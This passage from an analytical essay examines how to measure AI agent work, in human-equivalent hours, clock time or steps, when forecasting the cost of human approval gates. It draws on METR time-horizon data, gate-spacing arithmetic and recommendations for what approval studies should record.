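People work at different speeds, and most of METR's participants are new to the code. A developer who knows the shop might need only 20 hours for the payment job. Each task in METR's data typically has about four human attempts, and for 29% of tasks an expert estimated the time because there were no usable measurements. Measurements are scarcer for long tasks. In the January suite, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times (METR, 2026).

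Using the arithmetic mean of successful attempts instead of the geometric mean would raise the average human times by about 25%, according to METR's January post. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) cut some recent horizons by up to 20% after correcting a modelling mistake that had inflated them.

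An error that scales all human times by the same factor doesn't change a growth exponent. For a similar reason, the doubling time in ErnestScribbler's analysis always changed by less than 10%. But an error that depends on task length would change the exponent. If faster people attempted the longer tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and a cost exponent based on them would be too high.

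Random errors in the estimates of human time make the fitted exponent too low. Suppose the tasks in a study typically differ from the average length by a factor of four, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of the true lengths is then four times the variance of the errors, and the fitted exponent is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the true one. Approval time that grows linearly with task length would appear to have an exponent of 0.8.

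### An hour of human work isn't always equally hard for an agent

Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relationship in METR's model with a flexible curve and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A study of approval gates on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes might find that rejections barely increase with length, but its results would be a poor guide to longer tasks.

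The kind of work matters even more. According to METR's January post, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for vision-based computer use than for software and research tasks. An hour of clicking through the payment provider's website may therefore need far more correction than an hour of writing code.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmark horizons are also a poor guide to everyday work. He finds that horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from METR's data, are 33 times OpenAI's horizon for its own internal work and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because METR did not measure the same models. Even so, a team that uses human-equivalent hours to forecast rejections should use results from its own kind of work.

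### Clock time and the 42-minute turn

Clock time is the natural unit for measuring waits, because a reviewer's office hours, a cache that expires after five minutes and a Friday deadline don't depend on how many steps the agent has taken. Time away from the task may also affect how much the developer forgets, although the evidence suggests this effect is small.

Clock time is easy to confuse with human-equivalent hours. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code's turns last and found a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that these times aren't directly comparable with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which measures how long the task would take a person.

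A rough conversion shows how much the unit could matter. Akewar and Ranjan's figures imply an average run time of about 3.5 minutes for tasks that their benchmark rates at 15 minutes to an hour of human work. The agent was therefore 4 to 17 times as fast as a person. At those speeds, a 42-minute turn would cover 3 to 12 human-equivalent hours, a range that includes the five-hour horizon.

Anthropic may be right to suggest that people give agents less freedom than the models can handle, but the gap between 42 minutes and five hours is weak evidence for this, because the difference in units could account for the whole gap. The conversion between the units is also uncertain, because it uses a different model and small tasks, and because a turn may cover only part of a task.

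Run time also varies for the same task. A faster model or more subagents can shorten a turn, while more ambitious users can lengthen it. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions. It doesn't publish exact times because they vary so much with the provider and the agent's setup.

A task that runs for a long time also may not give a reviewer much to inspect. On a research project, one step might start a training run that lasts three days. A developer who reviews the agent's work after every eight hours of run time could have nothing to read at several reviews and hundreds of edits at another.

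Requests can wait longer for approval when agents are faster. If a team keeps the same number of agents running and each works twice as fast, requests may arrive nearly twice as often. The reviewer's queue then gets longer, although each task has the same number of steps and human-equivalent hours.

### Steps per human-equivalent hour

Akewar and Ranjan's tasks also give a rough conversion from steps to human-equivalent hours. The runs had 29 to 117 tool-call boundaries per hour of human work, or 3 to 13 of their larger steps. The ranges are wide because the benchmark rates each task only as taking between 15 minutes and an hour.

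One cost model posted on an online forum assumes 50 to 120 steps per human-equivalent hour, close to the tool-call count. At 80 steps per hour, the payment job would take a person only five hours, so an agent that spent 20 hours on it would be slower. Assuming ten steps per human-equivalent hour makes sense only if each of the agent's three-minute steps includes several tool calls.

These figures can't show whether steps grow in proportion to human-equivalent hours, because the 12 tasks all come from one difficulty band. The exponent of 0.8 used above is therefore only an illustration. To estimate it, researchers would need runs by the same agent on tasks of very different lengths.

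### When a new model needs half the steps

Suppose a new model finishes the payment job in 200 steps instead of 400, still at three minutes per step. It may have stopped making useless edits, in which case each step still takes 15 seconds to inspect. Or it may do twice as much in each step, in which case each step takes 30 seconds to inspect. The developer keeps a gate every 20 steps in both cases.

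| | Old model | New model, fewer useless steps | New model, larger steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Approval time | 200 min | 100 min | 150 min |
| Approval time per step | 0.5 min | 0.5 min | 0.75 min |
| Approval time per human-equivalent hour | 5 min | 2.5 min | 3.75 min |
| Approval time per hour of run time | 10 min | 10 min | 15 min |

With larger steps, approval takes the developer 50% more time per step but 25% less per human-equivalent hour. The human-equivalent figure is the right one for a manager who wants to know whether the new model saves the developer's time on this job.

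Gate spacing may have to change as well. In the earlier example, with an error rate of 1% per step and a review cost of 16 steps, the best spacing was 33 steps. If each step does twice as much work, it has about twice the chance of an error, and a review costs as much as 8 steps instead of 16. The formula then gives a spacing of about 16 steps, which covers about the same amount of work as before. A team that kept its gates 33 steps apart would put twice as much work at risk between gates, and its total cost would be about 16% above the minimum.

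If the new model has only stopped taking useless steps, and its error rate per step is the same, the best spacing between approval gates is still 33 steps, so the job has half as many gates. The team can't tell whether this has happened from the step count alone, so it has to look at what the steps contain.

Counting interventions can mislead in the same way. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. If each intervention had also taken 64% longer, people would have spent as much time per session on interventions as before. METR considers this kind of change likely in its January post, because an agent that fails less often will probably fail in more complicated ways.

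### A unit for each cost

No single unit suits every part of the cost of approval, so forecasters should calculate each part in its own unit and then convert the results into reviewer hours, calendar time or dollars.

| Cost or decision | Most suitable unit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review cost | Number of gates | The reviewer pays it once per review |
| Inspection time | New work to inspect, such as changed lines or tool calls | Similar steps can contain very different amounts of work |
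| Waiting time | Clock time | It depends on queues and office hours |
| Resumption lag | Number of returns, with time away and work missed recorded separately | The evidence doesn't yet show which matters most |
| Rework | Discarded steps, converted to run time and dollars | Later steps may depend on the error |
| Reloading the agent's context | Tokens, plus the length of the wait | The price depends on context size and whether the cache has expired |
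| Whether to delegate the task | Human-equivalent hours | The alternative is to do the work by hand |

### What a study should record

METR's January post lists what researchers would need to measure to convert time horizons into faster research. They would have to record how long a person spends prompting the agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand, which requires detailed editor logs or screen recordings. A study of approval gates needs similar data. For each task, it should record:

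- The human-equivalent hours, estimated before the run by at least two people, with measured times for a sample of tasks. The estimators' familiarity with the code matters too.
- Every model call and tool call, with its start and end time and the subagent that made it. Other researchers can then count steps in their own way.
- The model version, the harness and the computing service, since any of them can change the run time.
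- Four times at each gate: when the agent sent the request, when the reviewer opened it, when she made her first useful move and when she decided.
- The amount of new work at each gate, how much earlier work the reviewer reopened, her decision and the steps that a rejection discarded.
- Errors that people found after approval, so that a reviewer who skims doesn't look more efficient than one who checks.

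The tasks should also vary widely in length. If one task is twice as long as another, exponents of 0.8 and 1 predict costs for the longer task that differ by only 15%, and variation between reviewers could easily hide that gap. If it is 16 times as long, the predictions differ by 74%.
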